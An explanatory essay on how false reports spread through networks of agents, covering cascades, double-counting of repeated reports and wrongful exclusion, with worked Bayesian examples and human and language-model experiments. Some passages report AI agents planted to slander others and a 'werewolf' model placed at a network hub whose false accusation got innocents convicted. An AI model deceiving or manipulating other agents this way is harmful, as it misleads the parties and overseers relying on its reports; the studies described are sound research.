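# Reputational cascades and wrongful exclusion in networks of communicating agents

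## What is wrongful exclusion, and why do agents share reports at all?

Wrongful exclusion occurs when all or nearly all members of a network refuse to deal with one party because of something it did not do. It can happen wherever agents warn each other about bad partners. An *agent* here is any party that judges others and acts on its judgments, whether a person, a program or an AI model with tools. Economists, biologists, psychologists and computer scientists have each studied part of the problem, and recent experiments have extended this work to networks of language models, the AI systems that read and write text.

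In an invented network, twelve agents trade small services. The baker pays the courier to deliver a parcel, the courier leaves it with a neighbour, and the baker finds an empty doorstep. The baker tells the printer and the florist that the courier kept the money and did nothing. This message is a *report*, and the courier is its *target*. The report is *first-hand* because the baker describes what it observed itself. The printer repeats the story to five others, who receive a *second-hand* report because the printer only heard about the events. Within a week, ten of the other eleven agents refuse to use the courier. This is *exclusion*, and it is wrongful because the courier did deliver the parcel. The roofer, who takes deposits and never turns up, keeps finding customers. The roofer is a *missed offender*, a target that misbehaved but that the others still accept.

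The agents also have evidence of their own. The florist has used the courier forty times without trouble and has told nobody, so that experience is a *private signal*, meaning imperfect evidence that others do not see. If the baker's story makes the florist a little warier, the florist is *herding*, which means moving a judgment towards what others have judged. If the mason, the joiner and the glazier each turn the courier away because earlier agents did, and would have done so whatever their own dealings had shown, those three form a *cascade*. The network may still return, without outside help, to the opinion that independent judgments would have given, which is called *self-correction*. A record of who first made the report and who passed it on, its *provenance*, would show that every warning came from the one doorstep. A habit of asking for the delivery slip before repeating the accusation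 would be a *damping mechanism*, meaning a rule or habit that makes a false report less likely to lead to an exclusion.

### What sharing buys

If these agents never discussed each other, the courier would be safe, but the roofer would prosper because each of eleven customers would have to lose a deposit to learn what the roofer is like. If the first victim warns the rest, the roofer collects only one deposit, which may not be enough to make the fraud worthwhile.

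Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, prove a version of this for a game with no fixed end. Each round pairs agents who will never meet again. One of them, the donor, can give the other a benefit *b* at a smaller cost *c* to itself, and each agent switches roles in the next round with a new partner. If only the pair sees what the donor did, the sole equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no agent gains by departing alone) is that nobody ever gives. If recipients can broadcast what happened, giving can last if γ ≥ *c*/*b*, where γ is the weight an agent puts on the next round's payoff relative to this one's. An agent that gives loses *c* now and, because it keeps its good reputation, receives *b* a round later, which is worth γ*b* today, so giving is worthwhile when γ*b* is at least *c*. Universal refusal remains an equilibrium, for instance if recipients lie, so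 reports make cooperation possible but don't guarantee it.

The same researchers then had eight language models from 2024 and 2025 play the game, telling them to look after their own interests. The share of rounds in which a model gave ranged across models from 0 to 36% without messages and from 60 to 100% with public messages.

People behave similarly, and an experiment with human players separates the effect of reporting from the effect of excluding. Feinberg, Willer and Schultz (2014), in *Gossip and Ostracism Promote Cooperation in Groups*, put 216 participants into groups of four. Each person received 10 points a round and chose how many to contribute to a fund, which the experimenters doubled and split equally, so each point contributed returned half a point to the contributor. Groups changed after each round. When nobody could send messages, people contributed an average of 17.5 out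 of a possible 60 points over six rounds. When players could send a note about one partner to that partner's next group, the average rose to 29.8. When the next group could also vote a member out before play began, it rose to 42.9, even though people sat out 15% of the rounds and those were counted as zero. Part of the increase came from deterrence, since in the first round, before anyone had written a note, players contributed 6.8 points with both options available and 4.9 with neither.

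A warning is also a cheap way to punish someone. In *Gossip Versus Punishment*, Wu, Balliet and Van Lange (2016) gave some of their 265 participants the option to warn a group member's future partners, and some the option to pay to fine a member. The option to warn raised average earnings over four rounds from 55.9 to 64.3 points, while the option to fine lowered them from 65.0 to 55.2. Contributions were also higher with the option to warn, at 7.4 points a round compared with 6.4, but the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

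None of this tests what happens when reports are wrong. Feinberg's players saw exactly what each partner had paid in, and their notes went no further than the first recipients, so honest mistakes had little chance to arise or grow. Agents outside a laboratory see less. Wu and Silva (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, found that sharing opinions encouraged cooperation among software agents that learn by trial and error, but they also warn that it may lead agents with partial views to agree on an inaccurate assessment.

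AI agents already judge each other in public. Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents only, registered 2.6 million of them in its first weeks, according to *Agents of Chaos*. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes an internal platform where agents vote on each other's posts and a low score restricts access to some tools. Shared rating services also exist, such as the registry that *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examines. Others have proposed reporting lines. For example, *AIs as Whistleblowers* argues that AI systems should pass evidence of misconduct to a company's internal channel.

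### Spreading, believing and acting

A report loses the courier business only after agents pass it on, believe it, and refuse to deal with the courier. The phrase "ruined reputation" does not distinguish these three stages. Pinyol, Sabater-Mir and colleagues (2012), in *Reputation-based decisions for logic-based cognitive agents*, treat them as separate decisions that a software agent has to make: whether to spread an evaluation of a partner, whether to believe it, and how to behave towards that partner. They complain that designers had worked mostly on belief and improvised the other two.

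Reports usually spread easily. Engineers use gossip protocols to keep large computer systems synchronized. In these protocols, each informed machine regularly picks a peer and passes the news on. The time to reach everyone grows only with the logarithm of the network's size, as Khan, Habiba and Khan (2025) note in *A Gossip-Enhanced Communication Substrate for Agentic AI*. If every informed agent told one new agent per round, a report would reach all twelve of our traders in four rounds, a thousand agents in ten and a million in twenty.

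*Repage* (Sabater, Paolucci and Conte, 2006) distinguishes an agent's own evaluation of a target, called image, from its belief about what people commonly say of the target, called reputation. Someone who remarks that people call the courier a cheat vouches only that people say so. A bad reputation can therefore circulate in a population where most members think it undeserved. Zhu and colleagues saw something close to this when they planted two attackers who never gave, praised each other and invented criticism of everyone else. With most of the models, the ordinary agents checked the accusations against their own experience, discounted them and ended up better off than the attackers. It probably helped that the attackers kept cheating, which gave the others a reason to doubt their word, and a liar who otherwise behaves well would be harder to discount.

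An agent may also believe an accusation without acting on it. The florist may be convinced that the courier is guilty but keep hiring him because he is the only courier in town. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) allows for this by defining reputation as an agent's public, verifiable history and trust as a private threshold that depends on the task. The same history can be good enough for delivering flowers but not medicines.

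### How much one report should count

Bayes' rule fixes how far a piece of evidence should move a belief, and it is easiest to use with odds. Odds of 19 to 1 that a target is good mean nineteen good targets for every bad one, a probability of 95%. The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is the number of times more probable it is if the target is bad than if the target is good. The rule is then a single division:

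odds of good after the evidence = odds of good before it ÷ likelihood ratio

Suppose the baker flags 50% of the bad targets it deals with and 10% of the good ones. A flag from the baker then has a likelihood ratio of 50/10, or 5. An agent that starts with odds of 19 to 1 that the courier is good should, after hearing the flag, move to 19 ÷ 5, or 3.8 to 1. That still leaves a probability of 3.8/4.8, or 79%, that the courier is good.

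Counting targets gives the same result. Among 1,000 targets, 950 are good and 50 are bad. The baker flags 95 of the good ones and 25 of the bad ones, so 95 of the 120 flagged targets are good. The baker is a fairly useful witness, but it meets so many good targets that most of its flags are mistakes, even with a low error rate. In a network where half the targets cheat, the same flag would leave the courier with odds of 1 to 5 of being good, a 17% chance. The absence of a flag is also evidence. If the baker deals with a target and raises no flag, the likelihood ratio is 50/90, and the odds that the target is good rise from 19 to 1 to about 34 to 1.

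Whether an agent should deal at 3.8 to 1 depends on the stakes. Dealing is worthwhile on average if the odds that a partner is good exceed the loss from a bad partner divided by the gain from a good one. An agent that gains 1 from an honest deal and loses 3 to a cheat should keep using the courier. An agent that would lose 10 should have dealt at the earlier odds of 19 to 1 but should refuse now, even though it thinks the courier is most likely innocent. So the courier can lose customers even if they are neither gullible nor careless.

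### Why the two errors pull against each other

Any rule for excluding targets based on reports will shut out some good targets and let in some bad ones. Suppose a second observer, exactly as reliable as the baker, judges the same 1,000 targets independently. The network can then require either one flag or two to exclude a target, and the average results are as follows.

| Rule for excluding a target | Good targets excluded, of 950 | Bad targets accepted, of 50 |
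|---|---|---|
| One flag from either observer | 180.5 | 12.5 |
| A flag from the baker, ignoring the other | 95 | 25 |
| Flags from both observers | 9.5 | 37.5 |

Requiring both flags before excluding an agent spares nearly all of the innocent but lets three quarters of the cheats through. With the same evidence, making the rule stricter or looser only reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. Better evidence, such as reports from an observer who makes fewer mistakes, can reduce both.

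Some models of cooperation suggest that missed offenders do more damage than wrongful exclusions. Giardini and Vilone (2016), in *Evolution of gossip-based indirect reciprocity on a bipartite network*, simulated agents who choose group members partly by hearsay and sometimes mishear it. They call mistaking a good agent for a bad one an "exclusion error" and mistaking a bad agent for a good one an "inclusion error". In groups of four, cooperators survived even when listeners made exclusion errors almost half the time. Inclusion errors hurt cooperation more, and errors in both directions hurt it most. Giardini and Vilone even suggest reversing the legal maxim that doubt should favour the accused. Nakamaru and Yokoyama (2014), in *The Effect of Ostracism and Optional Participation on the Evolution of Cooperation*, similarly found that cooperation collapsed in groups open to anyone but lasted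 in groups where every member had to approve a newcomer, so that one bad opinion was enough to keep a candidate out.

Using these results as advice calls for some caution. Both models measure whether cooperation survives in the population as a whole, so the harm to an innocent agent who is excluded, like the courier, counts for little if enough cooperators remain. Giardini and Vilone also simulate only random mishearing, which spreads its harm over many cooperators, and not deliberate slander, which can hurt the same agent repeatedly.

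### Mistakes, lies and distortions

The baker made an honest mistake. The 10% rate of false flags already includes such mistakes, and another observer with a different doorstep will usually not repeat them.

A malicious lie does not depend on the target's conduct. Suppose one observer in ten accuses every target, good or bad, and an agent cannot tell which observers do this. The chance of an accusation is now 55% for a bad target and 19% for a good one. The likelihood ratio drops from 5 to 2.9, so one accusation should lower the odds that the courier is good only to about 6.6 to 1, or an 87% chance. An agent that still uses a ratio of 5 gives the liars more influence than the evidence warrants.

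An accurate report can also be distorted as it is passed on, even if nobody lies. For example, the baker says that the parcel came late, and the printer repeats this as the parcel never having come. If a relay reverses one verdict in five, in either direction, a bad target still draws an accusation 50% of the time, but a good one now draws an accusation 26% of the time, because most verdicts on good targets are favourable and the relay turns a fifth of those into accusations. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.9. After one second-hand accusation, the odds that the courier is good should be about 9.9 to 1, or a 91% chance.

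Asking the baker directly would clear up the printer's distortion, but not the baker's own mistake. Correcting that would require checking the delivery slip or asking the neighbour. If the baker were lying, he or she would just repeat the lie when asked again.

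## How can agents who each reason correctly agree on a false verdict?

Agents who judge a target in turn often know what others decided before them. The printer knows that the baker has dropped the courier, and the florist knows what both of them decided. In 1992, two papers independently showed that such a sequence can end in a unanimous mistake, even if every agent is honest, sees every earlier verdict correctly and weighs it by Bayes' rule.

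Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, describes a hundred diners choosing in turn between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. At the outset, A has a 51% chance of being better. Each diner also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the one diner whose tip favours A happens to choose first and goes to A. The second diner infers the first diner's tip, finds that it cancels their own tip for B, and goes to A because of the initial 51%. The second diner would have gone to A with either tip, so this choice gives the third diner no new information, and the third diner reasons in the same way. All hundred eat at A, although their tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

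### How two verdicts settle the matter

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models a choice between accepting and rejecting, which is closer to the decision about a courier. Suppose customers decide one after another whether to use him. Each has a private signal that is right 70% of the time and sees who accepted and who refused before, but not why. The courier is initially as likely to be good as bad, and a customer gains as much from a good courier as it loses from a bad one, so it accepts him if he is more likely good than bad. A customer whose evidence is exactly balanced follows its own signal.

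A bad signal has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, and a good signal has the inverse, so one of each cancels out. The baker has only its own signal, so its verdict reveals that signal. The printer gives the same verdict as the baker if its own signal agrees, and if the two conflict, the evidence is balanced and the printer follows its own signal. The printer's verdict therefore also reveals its signal.

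If the baker and the printer both refused, the florist knows of two bad signals. A good signal of its own cancels only one of them, which leaves odds of 2.3 to 1 that the courier is bad, so the florist refuses whatever its own signal is. The mason, who comes next, therefore learns nothing from the florist's refusal. It has the same two informative verdicts to go on, so it refuses too, as does everyone after it. If the baker and the printer disagreed, their verdicts cancel and the florist is in the baker's starting position.

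Suppose the courier is in fact good. The first two signals then have the following probabilities.

| First two signals | Probability | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Both good | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 | Everyone accepts |
| Both bad | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | Everyone refuses |
| One of each | 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42 | The process starts again |

Since a split only restarts the process, the chance that the customers eventually shut out this innocent courier is 0.09/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 16%. By symmetry, they would eventually accept a bad courier equally often. The chance that the outcome is still unsettled falls from 42% after two verdicts to 1.3% after ten.

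A customer judging alone would be wrong 30% of the time, so a customer late in the sequence does better by following the others. The courier is worse off, because the customers' mistakes coincide when they decide in sequence. If the eleven customers judged independently, about three would refuse him on average, and nine or more would do so only about once in 1,700 cases. Deciding in sequence also wastes most of the customers' evidence. A majority vote on all eleven signals would condemn an innocent courier about 8% of the time, and with a hundred and one signals almost never, whereas the rate for the sequence stays at 16% however many customers join it.

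Suppose the baker refuses out of spite, and the others believe the refusal is honest. With probability 0.3, the printer has a bad signal and also refuses, and everyone after that refuses regardless of their own signal. With probability 0.7, the printer has a good signal and accepts, which cancels out the baker's refusal and returns the chance of exclusion to 16%. The total chance of exclusion is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.16, or about 41%. An honest mistake by the baker would have the same effect, but an honest baker makes that mistake only 30% of the time.

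These figures depend on what undecided customers do. In the original example of Bikhchandani and colleagues, they toss a coin, so a printer whose good signal contradicts the baker's refusal also refuses half the time. The chance that the first two verdicts both go against an innocent courier rises to 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.35), or 0.195, and the chance that they split falls to 0.21. With the coin toss, the chance that customers settle on refusing the courier is therefore 0.195 / (1 − 0.21), or about 25%, and a lie is even more effective.

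| What an undecided customer does | Exclusion if every verdict is honest | Exclusion if the first verdict is a lie |
|---|---|---|
| Follows its own signal | 16% | 41% |
| Tosses a coin | 25% | 74% |

Knowing that liars exist would not prevent the lock-in. If customers knew that one agent in ten refuses everybody, they would give a refusal a likelihood ratio of about 2.0 instead of 2.3. Two refusals would have a combined ratio of 3.9, which still outweighs one good signal. The lock-in also does not require anyone to count the same report twice, which is a separate error.

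A better-informed first judge can make wrongful exclusion more likely. Suppose the baker is right 75% of the time and everyone else 70%. The baker's verdict outweighs any single contrary signal, so the printer copies it, and so does everyone after the printer. The customers exclude an innocent courier whenever the baker is wrong, which is 25% of the time instead of 16%. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that everyone from the third agent on would be better off if the first agent's evidence were slightly less accurate than the others' instead of slightly more, because the second agent would then reveal its own evidence.

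Wrongful exclusion doesn't require even starting odds either. The high-stakes customers in the earlier example begin with odds of 19 to 1 that the courier is honest, but deal only at odds above 10 to 1. If the baker gets a bad signal, the odds fall to 8.1 to 1 and the baker refuses. If the printer also gets a bad signal, they fall to 3.5 to 1. A good signal would then raise the florist's odds only to 8.1 to 1, so the florist refuses whatever the signal, and so does everyone after. The same calculation as before gives an 11% chance that an honest courier ends up excluded. The customers can all infer from the verdicts that he is 78% likely to be honest, but that is too low for any of them to hire him.

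### When better evidence can reverse the verdict

A cascade of a thousand refusals rests on the same two signals as a cascade of three, so a little contrary evidence can break it. Suppose the neighbour, whose word is as reliable as one private signal, now tells everyone that the parcel did arrive. This report cancels one of the two bad signals. The next customer with a good signal is then undecided, follows that signal and accepts, and verdicts become informative again. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that under the coin-toss rule, even a public signal slightly weaker than a private one is enough to break the cascade, because the second refusal may have come from a coin toss.

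The neighbour's statement may not win back the courier's customers, because it only returns them to where they stood after one refusal, and from there the chance of exclusion is again 41%. Repeated public evidence works better. In a calculation by Bikhchandani and colleagues with signals that are right 75% of the time, the thousandth agent is in a correct cascade 81% of the time without public evidence, 86% if one public signal comes out per thousand agents on average, and 98% if ten do.

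Fragility can also harm a target in good standing. In another of their examples, the agents know there is a 5% chance that the true answer changes partway through. The signals are right 90% of the time, but the agents' behaviour reverses in more than 9% of cases, so it often reverses when the true answer has not changed. A rumour that the courier's business has new owners could have this effect even if it is false.

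Agents who reason correctly can agree on a false verdict because "accept" or "refuse" reveals little of what each agent knows. If the customers could see each other's signals, contrary evidence would accumulate and eventually overturn a mistake. Banerjee makes the same point with agents who each announce a best estimate on a continuous scale. Later agents can infer the exact evidence behind each estimate, and the estimates converge on the truth. He also proves that in a large enough population, agents do better on average if the first few have to choose without seeing anyone else's choice.

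Even with plain verdicts, a group can eventually learn the truth if there is no limit to how strong a private signal can be. *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* (Smith and Sørensen, 2000) introduced this condition. *Beyond Unbounded Beliefs* defines it as the possibility that a single signal, however unlikely, brings an agent arbitrarily close to certainty, whatever the agent believed before. In the courier example, no signal has a ratio above 2.3, so two refusals can outweigh any later customer's own evidence. If signals had no upper limit, some customer would eventually have evidence strong enough to accept the courier despite any number of refusals. The others would realise that only very strong evidence could explain the acceptance, and they would change their minds too. A wrong consensus could therefore never be permanent, although it could last a long time because such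 strong evidence may be very rare.

Learning can also fail in another way when agents want different things. Smith and Sørensen show that beliefs may settle at a point where past choices teach nobody anything decisive, while agents of each type continue to split between the two options. The courier would then keep some customers, but his record of acceptances and refusals would never clear him. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a review of three decades of this research, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2024) likewise distinguish inaccurate decisions and fragile mass behaviour from a complete blockage of learning, which they associate with cascades.

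### What people did in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, turned the model into a game. One urn contained two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and the other contained one *a* and two *b*. The experimenters chose an urn at random, and six participants in turn looked at one ball in private, put it back and announced which urn they thought it came from. Each ball indicated the correct urn two thirds of the time. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the draws made one possible, and some cascades settled on the wrong urn.

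Six decisions leave little time for a cascade to break, so *Self-Correcting Information Cascades* (Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, 2007) used much longer sequences. Students at two Californian universities, in groups of 20 or 40, guessed which of two urns was in use, earning $1.00 for a right guess and $0.10 for a wrong one. Each ball drawn indicated the right urn with a probability of either five in nine or six in nine. According to the model, nearly every sequence should have contained one cascade that lasted to the end. The working-paper version gives these counts, where a cascade is unbroken if nobody later went against it.

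| Signal right | People in sequence | Sequences | With an unbroken first cascade | Average number of cascades | Broken wrong cascades followed by a right one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in 9 | 20 | 116 | 5 | 3.5 | 22.7% |
| 5 in 9 | 40 | 56 | 0 | 7.5 | 11.0% |
| 6 in 9 | 20 | 90 | 12 | 3.0 | 30.5% |
| 6 in 9 | 40 | 60 | 8 | 3.7 | 20.0% |

Somebody broke the cascade in 297 of the 322 sequences. In 84% of the breaks, that person had drawn a ball that contradicted the cascade, so later players could learn from the break. Goeree and colleagues explain this with a model in which people sometimes choose against their own best judgment, but do so less often when the mistake would cost them more. In this model, every choice carries some information, and beliefs approach the truth if the sequence is long enough. Participants also appear to have given their own signals more weight than Bayes' rule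 prescribes, which sped up the group's learning.

For someone in the courier's position, these results are only moderately reassuring. When a wrong cascade broke, a right one replaced it over 21% of the time, compared with under 6% for the reverse. But nearly four fifths of the wrong cascades that broke formed again around the same wrong answer. Cascades also held much better when the signals were more accurate. In one extra session with 20 people and signals that were right 75% of the time, 28 of 30 sequences had an unbroken cascade. More accurate evidence should make wrong cascades rarer, but it may also make them harder to break.

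In the experiments, about 85% of the participants whose evidence was balanced followed their own signal, which is closer to the rule that undecided agents always do so than to the rule that they toss a coin. If 85% of undecided agents follow their own signal and signals are correct 70% of the time, the general formula derived by Goeree and colleagues gives a 19% chance of wrongful exclusion. The chance is 16% if they all follow their own signal and 25% if they toss a coin.

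### Why a shunned partner stays shunned

Every participant in these experiments saw a ball, even during a cascade. Outside the laboratory, much of what an agent knows about a partner comes from dealing with that partner, and an agent that refuses to deal stops learning in this way.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, examined this problem for anyone who learns from experience. Someone who repeats what went well and avoids what went badly will soon correct an overly favourable opinion, because further experience will contradict it, but an overly unfavourable opinion prevents the experience that would correct it. They call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark about a cat that sits on a hot stove lid once and then never sits on a cold one either.

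A small calculation shows how large the effect can be, even for an agent that never listens to others. The florist starts out thinking a courier is equally likely to be good or bad, and each delivery gives a signal that is right 70% of the time. The florist keeps a tally, adding a point after a delivery that seems fine and subtracting one after a delivery that seems bad. It stops using the courier once the tally falls below zero, which is as soon as the courier is more likely bad than good.

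Let *r* be the probability that a good courier's tally ever falls one point below where it started. The next delivery seems bad with probability 0.3, which lowers the tally by one point immediately. It seems fine with probability 0.7, which raises the tally by one point, so the tally must then fall by two points, which has probability *r*². So *r* = 0.3 + 0.7*r*², and the solution that applies is 3/7, or about 43%. The florist gives up on 43% of good couriers and never finds out that it was wrong, although a good courier's tally would always recover if the florist kept receiving evidence about it. The florist also gives up on every bad courier, after an average of two and a half deliveries, so only its mistakes about good couriers are permanent.

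A florist that expected to need many more deliveries would have reason to tolerate a few more bad ones before giving up, since it would gain more from finding a good courier. This would lower the 43%, but as long as the florist gives up at some point, it will still lose some good couriers permanently.

*Why Most People Disapprove of Me* (Denrell, 2005) applies the same reasoning to the impressions people form of each other. People seek out those they like and avoid those they don't, so bad first impressions are more stable than good ones. The exception is someone people have to meet anyway, such as a neighbour or a colleague, because they keep getting evidence about that person whatever their first impression was. A courier who also delivers to the shop next door to the florist has a chance to be seen doing the job properly, unlike one who works alone and depends on being chosen.

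When a whole network excludes an agent, all its members lose access to this evidence. A cascade is fragile only if new evidence can still arrive, and once all eleven customers have stopped using the courier, none of them will see another delivery unless one agrees to a trial. But the customers who keep hiring the roofer keep losing deposits, and so keep discovering what the roofer is like. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that stigma can begin with a cascade of rejections, and give the example of a job seeker whose gaps in employment reveal that earlier employers said no. They do not test this example, but the loss of evidence would make the stigma worse, since someone without a job cannot show how well they work.

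### Agreeing in public and doubting in private

In all the examples so far, customers refuse the courier because they think refusing is the better bet. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, describe another way to reach a unanimous verdict. In what they call a *reputational cascade*, people voice a judgment they may privately doubt, because disagreeing would harm their own standing. The term refers to the speaker's reputation. When customers infer from each other's refusals that the courier is bad, Kuran and Sunstein would call it an informational cascade, even though the judgments are about the courier's reputation.

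Informational and reputational cascades often occur together. Kuran and Sunstein studied public alarms over hazards such as the chemical waste buried at Love Canal in New York State and Alar, a chemical used on apples. They argue that some people believed the danger was serious because others seemed to believe it, and that some who had doubts kept quiet to avoid looking callous or ignorant. Campaigners with something to gain could set off both processes by keeping a vivid example in the public eye.

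Suppose one of a courier's eleven customers, the baker, accuses him, and the other ten think he is innocent. The printer will nevertheless express agreement once one other customer has condemned the courier, the florist once two have, the mason once three have, and so on up to the eleventh customer, who needs ten. All eleven end up condemning him. If the printer had needed two others instead of one, the baker would have remained alone. The outcome can therefore depend on how timid one customer is, and it is almost no evidence of whether the courier is guilty.

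How to clear the courier's name depends on why customers conform. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that conformity enforced by penalties for dissent grows stronger as more people conform, whereas an informational cascade does not. The neighbour's statement that the parcel arrived could break an informational cascade, but it would do much less for customers who already believe the courier and are afraid to say so. They would need to learn that others also doubt the accusation, or to have a way to deal with the courier unseen.

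Agents may also copy others to look competent. In Scharfstein and Stein's model, agents gain by convincing an employer that they are right. Banerjee contrasts this earlier model with his own, in which agents receive the full return on their choices and so have no such reason to conform, but herd anyway. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, repeated the urn experiment and added a version that rewarded participants for conforming. They compare this version to proceedings where people have an incentive to make their reports agree with those of others. They observed substantial cascades.

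The courier sees the same eleven refusals in every case. Asking each customer about him in private would help tell the cases apart, because customers in an informational cascade would repeat their public verdict and those in a reputational cascade would not. But the high-stakes customers described earlier would also say that he is probably honest, and they would still refuse to hire him.

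## What happens when one report is counted many times?

An informational cascade can form even if every agent counts the evidence correctly, but agents who count one observation several times can be wrong with far more confidence. Suppose the florist starts with odds of 19 to 1 that the courier is good. The baker's accusation, with its likelihood ratio of 5, lowers those odds to 19 to 5, which is a 21% chance that the courier is bad. Then the printer accuses him too. The florist should divide the odds by 5 again if the printer watched a different delivery, but leave them unchanged if the printer is only repeating the baker.

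| Accusations heard | Chance the courier is bad, if all repeat one observation | Chance the courier is bad, if each rests on a separate observation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 21% |
| 2 | 21% | 57% |
| 3 | 21% | 87% |
| 4 | 21% | 97% |

A florist that mistakes echoes for separate observations reads the last column when it should read the middle one, and this affects what it does. For example, a customer that could lose three times what it could gain would keep the courier after one accusation but drop him after a second, which lowers the odds that he is good to 0.76 to 1.

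Often the florist cannot tell which column applies. Suppose the printer is equally likely to have seen something itself or to be repeating whatever the baker says. The printer will then back up the baker's accusation 75% of the time if the courier is bad and 55% of the time if he is good. This gives the second accusation a likelihood ratio of only 1.4, which raises the chance that the courier is bad from 21% to 26%. Even a moderate suspicion of copying should remove most of a second report's weight, because two agents rarely make separate false accusations against an innocent target, but one false accusation is easily repeated.

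### Averaging the neighbours' opinions

In *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003) named the failure to allow for repetition *persuasion bias*. In their model, an agent's influence on the group depends on both how well connected and how accurate it is.

The standard model of such agents comes from the statistician Morris DeGroot, who published it in 1974. In each round, every agent replaces its opinion with a weighted average of the opinions it hears:

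*p*ᵢ(*t*) = *T*ᵢ₁*p*₁(*t*−1) + *T*ᵢ₂*p*₂(*t*−1) + … + *T*ᵢₙ*p*ₙ(*t*−1)

Here *p*ᵢ(*t*) is agent *i*'s opinion in round *t*, such as the probability it gives to the courier being bad, and *T*ᵢⱼ is the weight *i* puts on *j*'s opinion. Each agent's weights add up to 1 and never change.

In an example with five agents, the baker talks to the printer, the florist, the mason and the joiner, who talk only to the baker. Each agent gives equal weight to its own opinion and every opinion it hears. The baker wrongly puts the chance that the courier is bad at 90%, and the others put it at 5%.

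| Round | Baker | Each of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 5% |
| 1 | 22% | 47.5% |
| 2 | 42% | 35% |
| 3 | 36% | 39% |
| Eventually | 38% | 38% |

After one round, the baker's estimate is 22%, the plain average of the five starting opinions. If those opinions rest on equally good evidence, that is the best estimate available. But the other four agents' opinions now include the baker's mistaken accusation, and they report those opinions back in the second round. The baker therefore counts its own accusation again, through four reports, and its estimate goes back up to 42%.

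When links run both ways and agents weight everyone they hear equally, an agent's share in the final opinion is the number of opinions it hears divided by the total for all agents. The baker hears five and the others two each, so the baker's share is 5/13 and each of the others has 2/13. The final opinion is 5/13 × 90% + 8/13 × 5%, or 38%. Customers who refuse above 25% all drop the courier, though they would all have kept him if the group had settled on the plain average. If the printer had made the mistake instead of the baker, the group would have settled at 18% and the courier would have lost no customers.

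Adding more agents to the edge of this network hardly helps. With a thousand agents, 999 of whom start at 5% and talk only to the baker, the group still settles at 33%, because the baker's share never falls below a third. Golub and Jackson (2007), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, prove more generally that as a network grows, its members' opinions converge on the truth if and only if the most influential agent's share shrinks to zero. Naive averaging therefore works well in large networks without dominant members, because although everyone still counts repeated information, no single mistake gets repeated much more than the others.

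In the averaging model, all agents start with some evidence, but with an accusation, typically one agent saw something and the rest know nothing. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (Banerjee, Breza and colleagues, 2019) extends the model to this case and shows that an agent's influence is roughly proportional to how many uninformed agents first hear of the event through it. If the printer brings the story to five traders who had heard nothing, the printer's version carries a lot of weight even though the printer saw nothing.

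Agents who average their opinions can never become more certain than the most certain of them was at the start, but agents who add up evidence can. Eyster and Rabin (2010) studied *naive herding*, in which each agent assumes that every earlier opinion reflects only that person's private signal, overlooking that earlier agents also listened to each other. Suppose six customers announce in turn how likely they think the courier is to be bad. The baker announces its own signal, and the printer adds its signal to the baker's. The florist adds both announcements to its own signal, and so counts the baker's signal twice. The mason counts it four times, the joiner eight and the glazier sixteen. In every announcement after the first, the baker's signal weighs as much as all the later signals combined.

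Suppose the signals are right 70% of the time, the customers start from even odds, and the baker and the printer get bad signals while the next four customers get good ones. Counting each signal once gives odds of 5.4 to 1 that the courier is good. The glazier instead believes, at odds of about 770,000 to 1, that the courier is bad. Announcing full estimates lets Bayesian agents converge on the truth in Banerjee's model of herding, but it does not prevent this mistake.

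### The effective number of opinions

One number can describe how far a group's judgment depends on a few members. Let *q*ᵢ be the share of agent *i*'s starting opinion in the group's final opinion, with all shares adding up to 1. The effective number of opinions is

*N* = 1 / (*q*₁² + *q*₂² + … + *q*ₙ²)

The effective number *N* equals *n* if all *n* agents have equal shares, and 1 if one agent has the entire share. If the starting errors are independent and of similar size, the group's estimate is as accurate as a plain average of *N* separate opinions. *N* is 4.1 for the five traders, but only about 9 for the network of a thousand around the baker.

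Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, use this measure for language models, which may take in only part of what others send them. They score each source by multiplying how much of it an agent sees by the source's standing in the network. The agent divides its attention among sources in proportion to these scores raised to the power 1/β, where β is the width of attention. If one source scores twice as high as another, an agent with β = 1 gives it two thirds of its attention. With β = 10 the split is nearly even, and with β = 0.1 the stronger source gets 99.9%.

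The theorem covers a network where everyone's top source is the same agent, the hub, and the hub's own top source is some other agent. If no agent gives more than a share *x* of its attention to sources other than its top one, *N* is at most 2/(1 − *x*)². When *x* is a half, *N* is at most 8. As attention narrows further, *N* approaches 2, because the hub and its top source each end up with half the influence. The size of the network isn't in the formula, but it can matter indirectly, since agents with more sources to choose from need narrower attention to keep *x* below a half. With very wide attention and links that run both ways, *N* rises to a ceiling that depends on how evenly the links are spread, and it reaches *n* only if every agent has the same number of links.

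The researchers tested this on copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. One test used Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify a secret culprit. Each innocent player held one truthful alibi clue, and the clues together identified the werewolf. The researchers put the werewolf at the hub, where it accused an innocent player. With six players, the group convicted the wrong player in all 100 games when attention was narrow, but convicted the werewolf in 87% of games when attention was wide. When the werewolf made no false accusation, groups with narrow attention convicted it in 71% of games.

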